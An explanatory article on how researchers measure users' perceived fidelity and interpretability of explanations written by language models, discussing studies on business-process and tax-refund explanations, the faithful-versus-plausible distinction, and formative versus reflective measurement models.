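# Measuring how users perceive the fidelity and interpretability of explanations written by language models

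## What it means to measure the perceived quality of an explanation

An explanation is an account of why an event happened or a decision was made. Large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and reply to a written request, the prompt) now write explanations for many kinds of readers, such as a manager who asks why deliveries run late, a taxpayer who asks why a refund was smaller than expected, or an analyst who asks what a forecast is based on. To judge how good these explanations are, researchers often ask people to rate them.

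User ratings of an explanation measure its perceived quality, meaning how good it seems to the person reading it. Many researchers divide perceived quality into perceived fidelity, which is how true, complete and causally informative the explanation seems, and perceived interpretability, which is how clear, compact and understandable it seems. Both differ from actual fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what produced the outcome, so a well-written explanation can score high on both and still be wrong.

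### Three jobs for an explaining model

Researchers use the phrase "LLM-generated explanation" for at least three different tasks, and what the explanation has to match depends on what the model is explaining.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) test whether a user who has read a model's explanation of its own answer can infer what the model would write for a related input. They use news summaries and medical suggestions. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) treats the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer as the explanation. Users rated it for clarity of steps, ease of following, confidence and overall preference. They never saw the computation inside the network that produced the answer, so their ratings don't show whether the written steps led to it.

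A language model may instead put another system's output into words. For example, a standard method such as SHAP or LIME estimates how much each input pushed a forecasting program's prediction up or down, and the language model turns those numbers into a paragraph. *From XAI to Stories* (2026; "XAI" is short for explainable AI) tests this task on 660 explanations, graded by two language models. Supplying the SHAP or LIME numbers improved only the grade for relevance to an expert, and accounted for about 2% of the variation in that grade. The choice of language model accounted for up to 50% of the variation in grades. The models wrote coherent explanations from the context alone, so a coherent paragraph is poor evidence that the model used the numbers.

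A model may also write an explanation from facts it is given. In *How well can large language models explain business processes?*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 facts about how a pizza order, a parking fine or a loan application moves through an organisation, and asked it to explain delays. In *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations*, Limonad, Fournier and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about a tax office's procedure and an applicant's file, and asked them to explain what had happened to the refund application. The models had not caused the delays or decided the refund, and nobody asked how the models themselves worked.

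In these two studies, the explanation has to match events outside the model, which reach the model only through the prompt. Errors can arise because the facts in the prompt are wrong, or because the model garbles them, leaves some out or adds its own. Fahland and colleagues assume that the techniques that compute the facts are sound, and use the language model to blend the results into prose. Some of these facts are importance scores from a separate predictive model, so their study overlaps slightly with work that uses a language model to put another system's output into words.

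### The parking-fines prompt

A business process is a set of tasks that an organisation carries out in a certain order to reach a goal. The first study uses IBM's *SAX4BPM*, an open-source Python library that analyses the time-stamped records of such a process and passes the results to a language model. Fahland and colleagues illustrate the library with a parking-fines process whose records they generated with a simulator.

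An officer writes a ticket when a car without a disabled permit is parked in a prohibited lot. If the spot is hazardous, such as a sidewalk or crosswalk, the office issues an extended fine and calls a tow truck. The user wants to know why fines for hazardous parking take so long to process. The simulated records contain 249 such cases, and the library extracts three kinds of facts from them.

The order of activities comes from an algorithm that reads the time stamps and draws a graph of what follows what. In this graph, calling the tow truck comes after submitting the extended fine. Another algorithm looks for causal links, meaning activities whose timing changes the timing of others. It finds no link between the fine and the tow truck, so the office could do both at once. Last come the feature-importance scores, which rate how much various details of a case matter for predicting the delay:

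| Activity | Feature | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Check if hazardous parking | Region in the city | 0.1 |
| Submit extended fine | Filling out hazardous circumstances | 0.9 |
| Submit extended fine | Driver's credits | 0.2 |
| Call a tow truck | Choice of towing company | 0.6 |

The scores rank the features, but they add up to 1.8, so they are not shares of the delay. They reflect how heavily a predictive model relies on each feature, which is a matter of correlation, so the score alone doesn't support Fahland and colleagues' description of the top feature as the most important factor "causing" delays. The library puts all three kinds of fact into the prompt as structured text and adds the user's question, and the language model writes a reply.

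Suppose the reply were this invented example: "Describing the hazard takes up most of the time, and the office cannot call the tow truck until that paperwork is in." It reads well, and its first half fits the importance scores. But its second half wrongly presents order as cause, and the causal graph contradicts it. A driver who saw only the reply would have no reason to doubt it and might well give it the highest rating for fidelity.

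The choice of facts given to a model changes what it writes. For *Why are my Pizzas late?* (2023), Fahland, Fournier and colleagues simulated 10,000 pizza orders and asked ChatGPT which activities affected the decision to compensate customers for a late delivery. When the prompt described the order of activities, ChatGPT listed every activity that came before the decision. When it described the causal links, ChatGPT left out kneading the dough and fetching the sauce, which were not on the causal path to the decision. This was a single demonstration, and nobody rated the answers. Finding out whether readers consider the shorter, causally better list more faithful, or even notice the difference, would require asking them.

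### Constructs, dimensions and items

Nobody can directly observe how faithful an explanation seems to someone else. Psychologists have long had the same problem with attitudes and abilities, and researchers who study explanations have borrowed tools and vocabulary from psychology.

A *construct* is an abstract quality, such as perceived fidelity, that researchers score through questions because they cannot observe it. A *dimension* is a named part of a construct. For example, completeness is the part of perceived fidelity that concerns whether the explanation seems to cover everything relevant. Both studies use six dimensions, three for each construct. An *item* is a single statement in the questionnaire. One item from the business-process study reads, "The explanation encompasses all aspects and outcomes related to the condition." The "condition" is whatever needs explaining, such as the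 slow fines. For the tax-refund study, Limonad and colleagues reworded this item to ask about the status of the reader's application and dropped the word "outcomes."

Respondents answer each item with a *rating* from 1 to 7, a format that goes back to the psychologist Rensis Likert in 1932. If someone rates three statements about completeness 6, 5 and 6, and the researcher averages the ratings, the completeness score is about 5.7. Averaging treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. Respondents may not use the numbers that way, but most researchers accept the approximation.

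Two further terms describe how good the questionnaire is. The first is *reliability*, which means consistency. If a respondent gives a 6 to "the explanation covers everything relevant" and a 2 to "the explanation leaves nothing important out", at least one of the statements is measuring something other than completeness, or the respondent has stopped reading the statements. If many respondents answer like that, the average of the two statements means very little.

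*Validity* is whether a scale measures the quality it is named after. If respondents always gave matching answers to three items about completeness because they were reacting to how polished the prose was, the scale would be highly reliable, but it would measure style instead of completeness.

A scale for perceived fidelity is valid if it measures how faithful an explanation seems to readers, whether or not the explanation is true. If readers give the invented tow-truck reply a 7 because it strikes them as faithful, the scale has worked, but it would be a mistake to read the 7 as evidence that the reply was correct.

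### Why researchers ask about perception

One reason to measure impressions as well as correctness, despite that risk, is that impressions may have consequences of their own. Limonad and colleagues argue that citizens who find a tax office's explanations good will trust the office more and make more use of its online services. They cite earlier work that treats lack of trust as a main barrier to such use. Fahland and colleagues make a similar case for software inside companies.

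The argument is plausible, but neither study tests it, since neither followed respondents to see what they went on to use. According to the argument, perceived quality affects trust, but both teams' analyses treat respondents' existing trust in the language model as a background factor that may shift their ratings. Both effects could occur at once, and a questionnaire that people fill in at one sitting cannot separate them.

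A better reason, at least for interpretability, is that the quality depends on the reader to begin with. Fahland and colleagues define interpretability as how understandable an explanation is for humans, and humans differ. A paragraph that is perfectly clear to someone who analyses business processes for a living may lose the driver who has to pay the fine. The researcher who wrote the prompt is badly placed to judge this, and has to find out from readers. (Asking them whether they understood is not the only way to find out, since researchers can also test them.)

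The remaining reason is that ratings are fairly easy to collect and there is no standard alternative. Fahland and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on how to evaluate explanations, or even on what an explanation is, and they describe user studies as common practice. They note that they could have checked correctness by using a panel of experts or a language model as grader, or by computing precision and recall. Here, precision would be the share of the explanation's claims that the supplied facts support, and recall would be the share of the supplied facts that the explanation contains. Instead, the researchers read the generated explanations themselves, without scoring them, and showed respondents a correct explanation of their own for comparison. The ratings are therefore the study's only systematic evidence of quality, as they are for many claims that a model "explains well".

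### The two studies

The business-process study, by Fahland and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology and IBM Research in Israel, appeared in *Data & Knowledge Engineering* in 2025. The researchers tested whether people perceive a model's explanations as better when the prompt contains more knowledge about the process. They used GPT-4 throughout and varied the process knowledge in the prompt. They expected more knowledge to raise both perceived fidelity and perceived interpretability, and showed the explanations to 49 respondents.

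The tax-refund study, from IBM Research with partners in Greece, Italy and Cyprus, reversed the design by keeping the facts of each inquiry fixed and varying the language model. Limonad and colleagues wanted to know whether ratings could help a government agency choose among models. Their 128 respondents read replies to three applicants. One had to correct and resubmit a return because the income statements for March and June were missing, another received $100 less than expected because of an old debt, and a third wanted to know why an application had not progressed. Each prompt gave the model a description of the refund process, its causal links and the applicant's details, and limited the reply to 150 words.

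Limonad and Fournier co-wrote both papers. The tax-refund study adapts the questionnaire developed in the business-process study. It extends that study to a new setting and more models, but it is not an independent check on the questionnaire.

Newer models have superseded all five that the two teams tested: GPT-4 in the first study, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (70B), Granite 3 (8B) and Flan-UL2 (20B) in the second. The second study's ranking of its four models is therefore no use to an agency choosing a model now. The method does not depend on those models, and researchers were still using similar methods in late 2026. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed participants a language model's text directly beneath the XAI chart it explained, and measured perceived understanding and trust. *XAI-Arena* (2026) keeps the scale from 1 to 7 but uses a language model as the rater. Its average scores were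 4.82 for interpretability, 4.23 for faithfulness and 2.89 for actionability, which is how far an explanation helps the reader decide what to do.

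## Defining fidelity and interpretability so that people can rate them

Before anyone can rate an explanation's fidelity, the researcher has to decide what the explanation should be faithful to. The terms fidelity and interpretability come from explainable AI, a field that mostly explains predictive models and expects explanations to be faithful to the model. Fahland and colleagues kept the terms but asked for faithfulness to an event outside the model, so a participant's rating means something different in their study.

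### Where the two words come from

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed judging an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. They call an explanation interpretable if it describes a system's internals simply enough for a person to follow, in words that person understands. They call it complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

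A complete explanation of a neural network always exists, because one can print every parameter and operation. Nobody could read such a printout for ResNet, a well-known image classifier, which Gilpin and colleagues say has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. A sentence such as "the network looked for a beak" is easy to read but helps little in predicting what the network will do with the next picture. Because of this trade-off, Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge an explanation method along the whole curve from most readable to most complete.

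Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, replaced "completeness" with "fidelity", which they considered more common. They divided fidelity into soundness (the explanation is true to the model) and completeness (it contains enough information to work out the model's output from a given input). They divided interpretability into clarity (the explanation offers a single rationale, and similar ones for similar cases) and parsimony (it is compact). "Completeness" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the 2018 paper, where it covered all of accuracy.

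Researchers still haven't settled on a vocabulary. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) use interpretability as an umbrella term for faithfulness, robustness and utility. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications and merged soundness and completeness back into one criterion, because researchers can hardly measure them separately in practice. An interpretability score in one paper may therefore include what other researchers call fidelity, so it is risky to compare scores without reading the definitions.

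### Faithful or merely plausible

Researchers in natural language processing distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They drew partly on Herman (2017), who distinguished descriptive from persuasive explanations in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*.

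Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models that explain their own answers. They imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation cites the white blood cell count and serotonin levels. A doctor finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. If a student asks for the value of 5! (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), a faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised 120, which teaches the student nothing. The textbook multiplication would be more useful even if the model never performed it.

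Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not use people's judgements of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't understand the model's reasoning, so they can't check the explanation against it and can judge only how convincing it is. Researchers should not use explanations written by people as the standard either, because these record how a person would reason, and a faithful explanation of a model's bad decision should look bad.

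Showing that people perform better with an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words, and they make better decisions, although the highlights contain no information about how the model works.

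If a questionnaire asks participants how faithful an explanation is to the model's inner workings, their answers measure plausibility, because they have read the explanation but haven't tested it against the model's behavior. Researchers can run such tests, for instance by changing the input and observing what happens to the answer. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, uses this approach to compare the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. But different tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem.

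High ratings are a doubtful target. Gilpin and colleagues repeat Herman's warning that human evaluations favour simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on them may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. In *Automated Assessment of Fidelity and Interpretability*, Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai found that the two qualities moved in opposite directions in GPT-3.5 when they added a request for explanations "true to what I think" to a prompt with four worked examples. The explanations contradicted themselves less, but their faithfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.50.

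### From the model to the event

In the business-process study, fidelity means how faithful an explanation is to "the condition explained", such as delays in processing parking fines. People can observe this condition in the office where it arises, so Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is much weaker here. A clerk who handles the fines every day may know why they take so long and could recognise a false explanation.

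Fahland and colleagues, however, recruited computer science students, IBM employees and members of a Reddit community rather than clerks, and the parking office existed only in a simulation. Without help, these participants could have judged only plausibility, meaning whether the explanation sounded like something that might happen in an office.

Participants read a description of the process, the question, and then the researchers' own explanation, which both studies call the "ground truth". They had to rate the model's explanation against this reference. Limonad and colleagues did the same with the tax refunds. A participant who follows this instruction can see whether the two explanations agree and whether the model left anything out. The rating then measures perceived agreement with the reference, which is a better guide to accuracy than plausibility alone.

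The rating still depends on the reference and on participants actually comparing the explanation with it. If an explanation includes a real cause that the researchers overlooked, a careful participant may rate it lower. Fahland and colleagues write that showing the reference "ensured" that ratings were relative to participants' perception of the explanation's true correctness, but an instruction cannot ensure that. They acknowledge that they could have asked participants directly how correct each explanation was.

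Showing raters a reference may also make their ratings a poor guide to how intended readers would perceive the same text. A real taxpayer receives only the tax office's explanation, with no correct version beside it. This is a problem because the researchers studied perception for its possible effect on trust and use.

The role of the reference in rating interpretability is also unclear. Participants had to rate every statement relative to it, including those about clarity and compactness, and they may have wondered whether "compact" meant short in itself or shorter than the researchers' version. When Limonad and colleagues later asked language models for ratings, they used definitions that are easier to apply. Fidelity was alignment with the reference, and interpretability was how clear the text would be to a particular kind of reader.

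### The six dimensions

The table sets the business-process study's definitions of the six dimensions beside those of Markus and colleagues, to show what changed when the explanation no longer had to match a model. (Whether the dimensions make up the two constructs or merely reflect them is a separate question, which affects the statistics.)

| Construct | Dimension | Business-process study | Markus and colleagues |
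|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Completeness | Describes all the information relevant to the condition | Contains enough information to compute the model's output from an input |
| Fidelity | Soundness | Is truthful about the condition | Is truthful about the model |
| Fidelity | Causability | Provides the reasons why the condition occurred | No counterpart |
| Interpretability | Clarity | Is unambiguous | Offers one rationale, and similar ones for similar cases |
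| Interpretability | Compactness | Has a simple and compact form | Has a compact form that is not too complex (parsimony) |
| Interpretability | Comprehensibility | Fits the reader's understanding of the problem and of how to react to it | Another word for interpretability |

For a questionnaire, it makes sense to drop the part of clarity that concerns whether similar cases receive similar explanations, because a person who sees only one explanation cannot check this. Completeness, however, became harder to judge. One can test whether a text contains enough information to compute an output, but with "all the information relevant", readers must decide what is relevant unless the reference specifies it.

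### One refund, explained twice

An invented example based on the tax-refund study shows how the dimensions work. Suppose the tax office calculated a refund of $640, deducted an unpaid debt of $100 from an earlier year and paid out $540. The reference explanation states exactly this. The applicant asks why the payment was $100 short, and two models reply.

The first reply is clear but false: "Your refund was $100 lower because you did not send a receipt for your medical expenses. Without it, we could not count them as a deduction."

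The second is true but dense: "The office, having validated the return and determined eligibility, and having computed a refund of $640 from overpaid tax as adjusted for deductions, credits and residency, set off against that sum, prior to issuance, an outstanding liability of $100 attributable to an earlier assessment period, and remitted the balance of $540."

These are ratings, also invented, that a careful reader might give on the scale from 1 to 7:

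| Dimension | False reply, no reference | False reply, with reference | Dense reply, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Soundness | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Causability | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| **Average for fidelity** | **6.3** | **1.3** | **6.7** |
| Clarity | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Compactness | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Comprehensibility | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average for interpretability** | **6.7** | **5.3** | **3.0** |

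Raters without the reference score the false reply very highly on everything. When they have the reference, its fidelity scores fall sharply, as they should, and the two replies end up with opposite strengths, which is the pattern the two constructs should reveal.

Some of the ratings depend on how the reader interprets the definitions. The false reply gives a reason for the shortfall, but the wrong one. A reader who takes causability to mean "gives a reason" might rate it 6 instead of 1, which would raise the average for fidelity from 1.3 to 3.0. The dense reply is unambiguous, so it arguably deserves a 6 for clarity. Most people would still call it unclear, because in everyday speech "clear" means easy to follow.

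More surprisingly, the false reply's comprehensibility rating drops from 6 to 2 once the reader has seen the reference. The reply is no harder to understand, but it no longer fits what the reader knows about the case, so its falsehood lowers its score for interpretability.

### Should causability count as fidelity?

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, modelled the term "causability" on "usability". *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019), which Holzinger co-wrote, defines causability as the extent to which an explanation gives a user a specified level of causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a particular context of use. Causability therefore depends on what the reader comes to understand, so it would be closer to interpretability than to fidelity.

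The System Causability Scale, the questionnaire in the same paper, fits that interpretation. Its first item is about content, specifically whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors. Most of the other nine are about the user's experience, such as whether the user needed support to understand the explanations and whether the explanations arrived promptly.

Fahland and colleagues place causability under fidelity because, they say, it refers to the correctness of the underlying model, while comprehensibility refers to understanding. Their stronger defence is that they redefined causability as whether a text states the reasons for an event, which is a property of the text. Their study adds causal links to some of its prompts, so it needs a dimension that could measure the difference. The placement is reasonable on those terms, but a high causability score in their study does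 not mean what it would on Holzinger's scale. Changing "the reasons" to "the true reasons" in the definition would also help, so that readers don't give credit for false ones.

### Two ideas in one dimension

The definition of comprehensibility is the weakest of the six. An explanation is comprehensible if it "aligns with my understanding of the problem and how to react to it". Fahland and colleagues arrived at this definition by combining several qualities that earlier authors had listed separately, including coherence with the reader's existing beliefs, adaptation to the reader's background, and usefulness as a guide to action.

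Fit with the reader's beliefs is close to plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues also classify plausibility under interpretability, reasoning that people take in an explanation more easily when it matches their expectations, but they keep it as a separate criterion. Including it in comprehensibility is a problem because some of the most useful explanations correct a reader's mistake. A taxpayer who is sure that the debt was paid years ago may understand the office's explanation perfectly and still disagree that it fits their understanding of the problem.

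Understanding an explanation is also different from knowing how to act on it. Someone can understand exactly why a refund was short and have no idea how to dispute the debt. In *XAI-Arena*, the language model that rated explanations so low for actionability gave them its highest average rating for clarity. This is only indirect evidence about human readers, but it suggests that clarity and actionability should be scored separately.

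In the tax-refund study, the prompt template that Limonad and colleagues publish contains an instruction not to include any required actions. If participants took comprehensibility to include knowing how to react, they were rating the explanations partly on something the researchers had told the models to leave out.

### What the questionnaire leaves out

Fahland and colleagues wanted to measure qualities intrinsic to an explanation and its content rather than the user's experience of the system, so they left out satisfaction and usefulness. They also left out response time. Lage and colleagues had measured interpretability in 2018 by response time, satisfaction, and the number of questions about the situation that people answered correctly. Fahland and colleagues included participants' curiosity about the problem and trust in the model in the questionnaire only as background factors.

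There is a good case for excluding satisfaction. A taxpayer who has just learned that the office kept $100 may be dissatisfied with even a perfect explanation, and the rating would then reflect the money more than the text. Usefulness similarly depends on what the reader wants to do. But the researchers don't apply their test of being intrinsic consistently. Comprehensibility, as they define it, passes even though it depends on what the reader already thinks and on whether the reader knows how to react, so it is hard to see why usefulness fails.

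Their reason for omitting measured accuracy of understanding is less convincing. They say that comprehensibility and soundness already cover it, but those are ratings, and accuracy of understanding is a test result. A taxpayer who received only the false reply about the missing receipt might rate it 6 on both, then confidently give the wrong answer when asked why the refund was short. The researchers could have said instead that they set out to measure perception, which a comprehension test doesn't measure.

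## Deciding whether the parts form the construct or reflect it

In both studies, the score for perceived fidelity is an average of ratings for completeness, soundness and causability. These ratings may all reflect a reader's overall impression of how faithful the explanation is, or they may measure separate qualities that together make up fidelity. The choice between these interpretations determines whether the ratings should correlate, whether a researcher may drop a question that doesn't fit, and how much each part should count.

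Fahland and colleagues call fidelity and interpretability "formative constructs" when they state their hypotheses, which implies that each is made up of separate qualities. Later they test the internal consistency of each construct as a whole, a check better suited to ratings that all reflect a single impression. Limonad and colleagues write that three ratings "form" each perception, but they don't argue for this.

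### The two models as equations

In a *reflective* model, the construct causes the answers:

item = loading × construct + error

The loading is how much the answer to an item changes with the construct. The error is everything else that affected the answer, such as a distraction or an odd reading of the question. Suppose a reader perceives an explanation's completeness as two points above average, and three items about completeness have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The model predicts answers 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 points above average, plus or minus the errors. Because the three answers share a cause, they should rise and fall together.

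*An Assessment of Formative and Reflective Constructs in IS Research* (Freeze and Raschke, 2007) gives the example of perceived ease of use in information systems (IS). To measure it, people rate six statements about the software, including that it is flexible and that it is easy to learn. If they come to find the software easier to use, all six ratings should go up.

In a *formative* model, the parts produce the construct:

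construct = (weight 1 × part 1) + (weight 2 × part 2) + (weight 3 × part 3) + disturbance

The usual example of a construct formed by its parts is socioeconomic status, which depends on education, income and occupational prestige. These parts need not correlate, since a pay rise increases someone's status without changing their education. The disturbance is whatever belongs to the construct but is missing from the listed parts. For perceived fidelity, it might include proportion, since an explanation could list every true cause of a delay and still seem unfaithful if it gave a trivial cause as much space as the main one.

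Without the disturbance, the construct is a weighted sum of its parts, which many researchers call a *composite*. A plain average of three dimensions is a composite in which every weight is one third.

The difference affects how researchers revise the questionnaire. Suppose ratings for soundness correlate poorly with those for completeness and causability. A researcher who assumes a reflective model may delete the soundness items as bad indicators, and the remaining items will look more consistent. But users would no longer rate whether the explanation is true. If fidelity is formative, deleting those items changes what the scale measures, even though its name stays the same.

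### Applying the four rules to the six dimensions

In *Specifying Formative Constructs in Information Systems Research*, Petter, Straub and Rai (2007) take four rules from Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003) for choosing between formative and reflective models. The rules concern the direction of causation, whether the parts are interchangeable, whether they vary together, and whether they share causes and effects. Petter and colleagues advise researchers to apply the rules before collecting data, because the choice should follow from what the construct means.

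*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) gives a test for the direction of causation. The researcher imagines a change in one indicator and asks whether the construct would probably change too. *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* applies this test to the risks in a child's life. More substance use by the mother would increase the child's total exposure to risk, which favours a formative model.

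The same test works on the explanation of the tax refund. Suppose the tax office adds the year of the unpaid debt. The explanation now seems more complete, and therefore somewhat more faithful, but the reader has no new reason to think the other statements are true. The change in completeness changes perceived fidelity, so completeness helps form the construct. Now suppose the explanation stays the same, but a respondent misreads one questionnaire item about completeness and ticks 2 instead of 6. The explanation still seems just as complete to that person, so the items reflect perceived completeness rather than form it.

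The items within a dimension are also meant to be interchangeable, because they are different wordings of the same question, but most of the dimensions are not interchangeable. A thorough explanation that got the amount of the debt wrong could still score highly for fidelity if soundness were left out, as could a single true sentence if completeness were. Causability is easier to leave out, since an explanation that contains all the relevant information should already contain the reasons. In interpretability, compactness is the hardest to replace, because a ten-page letter can be unambiguous and understandable. Clarity and comprehensibility overlap more, because "clear" in everyday use can also mean "easy to understand".

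Items about the same dimension have to correlate, or something is wrong with them, but the dimensions themselves may or may not correlate. A longer explanation can be more complete but less sound, because it covers more and contains more mistakes. Cutting words makes an explanation more compact but may leave it ambiguous. But readers without a reference explanation may judge everything by plausibility, and then completeness, soundness and causability will correlate strongly. The correlations could therefore differ between people who see a reference explanation and people who don't, even though the definition of fidelity is the same for both.

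Correlations are a poor basis for deciding whether the parts form the construct or reflect it. Petter and colleagues warn that formative parts sometimes correlate just as reflective items do. Weak correlations are also poor evidence that the parts are formative, because the items may just be badly written. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* examines an index built by counting words and concludes that its data cannot settle whether the six components make up the index or reflect one underlying attribute.

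The dimensions also have different causes and effects. The 150-word limit in the tax-refund prompts directly affects compactness, while adding causal links to a prompt should mainly affect causability. A taxpayer who thinks an explanation is false may appeal, whereas one who thinks it is incomplete may phone the office for the rest. Two items about completeness, by contrast, should have the same causes and effects.

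The likely answer is a construct with two levels. The items reflect their dimension, and the dimensions form fidelity or interpretability. For fidelity:

item about completeness = loading × completeness + error (and likewise for soundness and causability)

fidelity = (weight 1 × completeness) + (weight 2 × soundness) + (weight 3 × causability) + disturbance

This structure is fairly common. Petter and colleagues give the published example of trustworthiness, which is formed by integrity, benevolence and ability, each measured with several reflective items. Other structures are also defensible. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that "service quality" can mean either a customer's overall evaluation, which is reflected in ratings of reliability and responsiveness, or a profile of separate attributes that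 helps managers decide what to fix.

Perceived fidelity has the same ambiguity. An agency comparing language models needs a profile to know whether a model leaves things out or makes things up. But the argument that good explanations increase trust in the tax office may depend more on the citizen's overall impression. A researcher interested in that impression should probably ask about it directly, as well as about its parts.

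### How the weights can reverse a result

In the pizza-delivery part of the business-process study, all participants read an explanation by GPT-4 of why deliveries were late. For 23 of them, the prompt had contained only feature-importance scores. For the other 24, it had also described the process. These are the average ratings for interpretability:

| Dimension | Scores only | Scores and process | Change |
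|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.69 | 4.37 | −0.32 |
| Compactness | 4.10 | 3.50 | −0.60 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.71 | 4.08 | +0.37 |

With equal weights, the change in interpretability is (−0.32 − 0.60 + 0.37) ÷ 3, or about −0.18. This is the difference Fahland and colleagues report, and it fits their conclusion that extra knowledge makes explanations less interpretable. But a researcher who thinks comprehensibility matters far more than clarity or compactness might give it a weight of 0.70 and the others 0.15 each. The change becomes (0.15 × −0.32) + (0.15 × −0.60) + (0.70 × 0.37), or about +0.12. The same ratings now suggest that process knowledge made the explanations more interpretable. If clarity and compactness share the remaining weight equally, the change becomes positive once comprehensibility's weight passes about 0.55.

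Either set of weights is defensible. A company that puts explanations on a crowded dashboard needs them to be short, while a tax office may accept two extra sentences if more people understand the letter. Equal weights are simple and make it harder for researchers to choose weights that produce the answer they want, but they still assume that each part counts equally toward interpretability.

However, the pizza ratings are weak evidence of any real effect. The standard error of a difference is roughly how far it typically strays from its true value by chance. The gain in comprehensibility is no larger than its standard error, at 0.37, and the drop in compactness is less than twice its standard error. Process knowledge may therefore not have affected the three dimensions differently.

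If the sign of an effect on the combined score depended on which positive weights were used, that would count against a purely reflective model. In such a model, a change in the construct changes each dimension by that dimension's loading times the change in the construct. If the loadings are all positive, the dimensions move in the same direction, so any set of positive weights gives the same sign. Opposite movements have to come from chance or from something that acts on a dimension directly.

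Sometimes the weights can't affect the direction of a result. In the parking-fines case, the same group gave the higher average rating on all three dimensions of interpretability, by 1.52 points for clarity, 0.81 for compactness and 0.88 for comprehensibility. If no weight is negative, any weighted average of these differences lies between 0.81 and 1.52. Researchers can easily check whether the differences all have the same sign, and the conclusion is much safer when they do.

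Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) shows that the variance of a weighted sum depends on the variances and covariances of its parts as well as on the weights. In one parking-fines group, the standard deviations were 1.56 for completeness, 0.96 for soundness and 1.38 for causability, which give variances of about 2.43, 0.92 and 1.90. If we ignore the covariances, which the study doesn't report, completeness accounts for about 46% of the variance in an equally weighted average and soundness for only about 18%. Whether a participant scores high or low on fidelity therefore depends much more on completeness than on soundness, even though soundness is the dimension that concerns truth.

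### Estimating the weights from data

Letting the data determine the weights is difficult because it requires *identification*, meaning that the data allow only one solution. Freeze and Raschke illustrate this with the equation 2x + y = 7, which has infinitely many solutions. Adding a second equation, x − 3y = 7, leaves only one, x = 4 and y = −1.

A formative construct on its own is like the single equation. Researchers have ratings for completeness, soundness and causability, but no separate observation of fidelity, so countless combinations of weights and disturbance fit the ratings equally well. To narrow them down, the construct needs at least two outgoing paths, meaning two things that it affects and that researchers can observe. There are three ways to provide them:

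- two items that reflect the construct directly, such as "Overall, this explanation gives a faithful account of what happened to my refund"
- two other constructs that fidelity affects, each with its own reflective items, such as willingness to rely on the explanation and intention to use the service again
- one direct item and one other construct

Freeze and Raschke prefer two direct items because the construct can then go anywhere in a larger model, as a cause or an effect. Two outgoing paths are necessary for a unique solution but don't guarantee one. The construct also needs a scale, for example, and Kruasom stresses that the whole arrangement of paths has to permit a unique solution.

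The questionnaire in the business-process study has three items for each of the six dimensions, plus items about trust and curiosity, but none about overall fidelity or interpretability. Trust can't serve as an outcome, because Fahland and colleagues treat it as an influence on the ratings. They can still average the dimensions without an outcome, because they fix each weight at one third and leave out the disturbance term, so they have nothing to estimate. A future study could add two overall items for each construct with little extra effort.

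### What simulations show about choosing the wrong model

Researchers often use a reflective model when a formative one would fit the construct better. Jarvis and colleagues found that 29% of studies in four leading marketing journals had specified constructs wrongly. In 39 papers from two information-systems journals, Petter and colleagues judged that 30% of the constructs were modelled as reflective but should have been formative. They classed another 11% as mixed, though deciding which type fits a construct involves judgement. Freeze and Raschke found that researchers had not specified either type for 71% of 170 constructs from 21 papers.

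To see how much harm this does, methodologists simulate data in which they know the true relationships. Most of this work concerns *structural equation models*, which estimate how items relate to constructs and how constructs affect each other at the same time. Petter and colleagues summarise a simulation by MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Jarvis (2005), who modelled formative constructs as reflective and varied the sample size from 125 to 875:

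| Construct modelled wrongly | Error in the estimated effect | Simulations that missed a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | 429% too high | None |
| The outcome | 84% too low | 19% |
| Both | 18% too low | 18% |

An estimate that is 429% too high is more than five times the true value. One explanation for the errors is that a reflective model includes only the variation that the items share, so it understates how much the construct varies. It then has to overestimate the construct's effects on other variables to fit the same data, and it underestimates other variables' effects on the construct.

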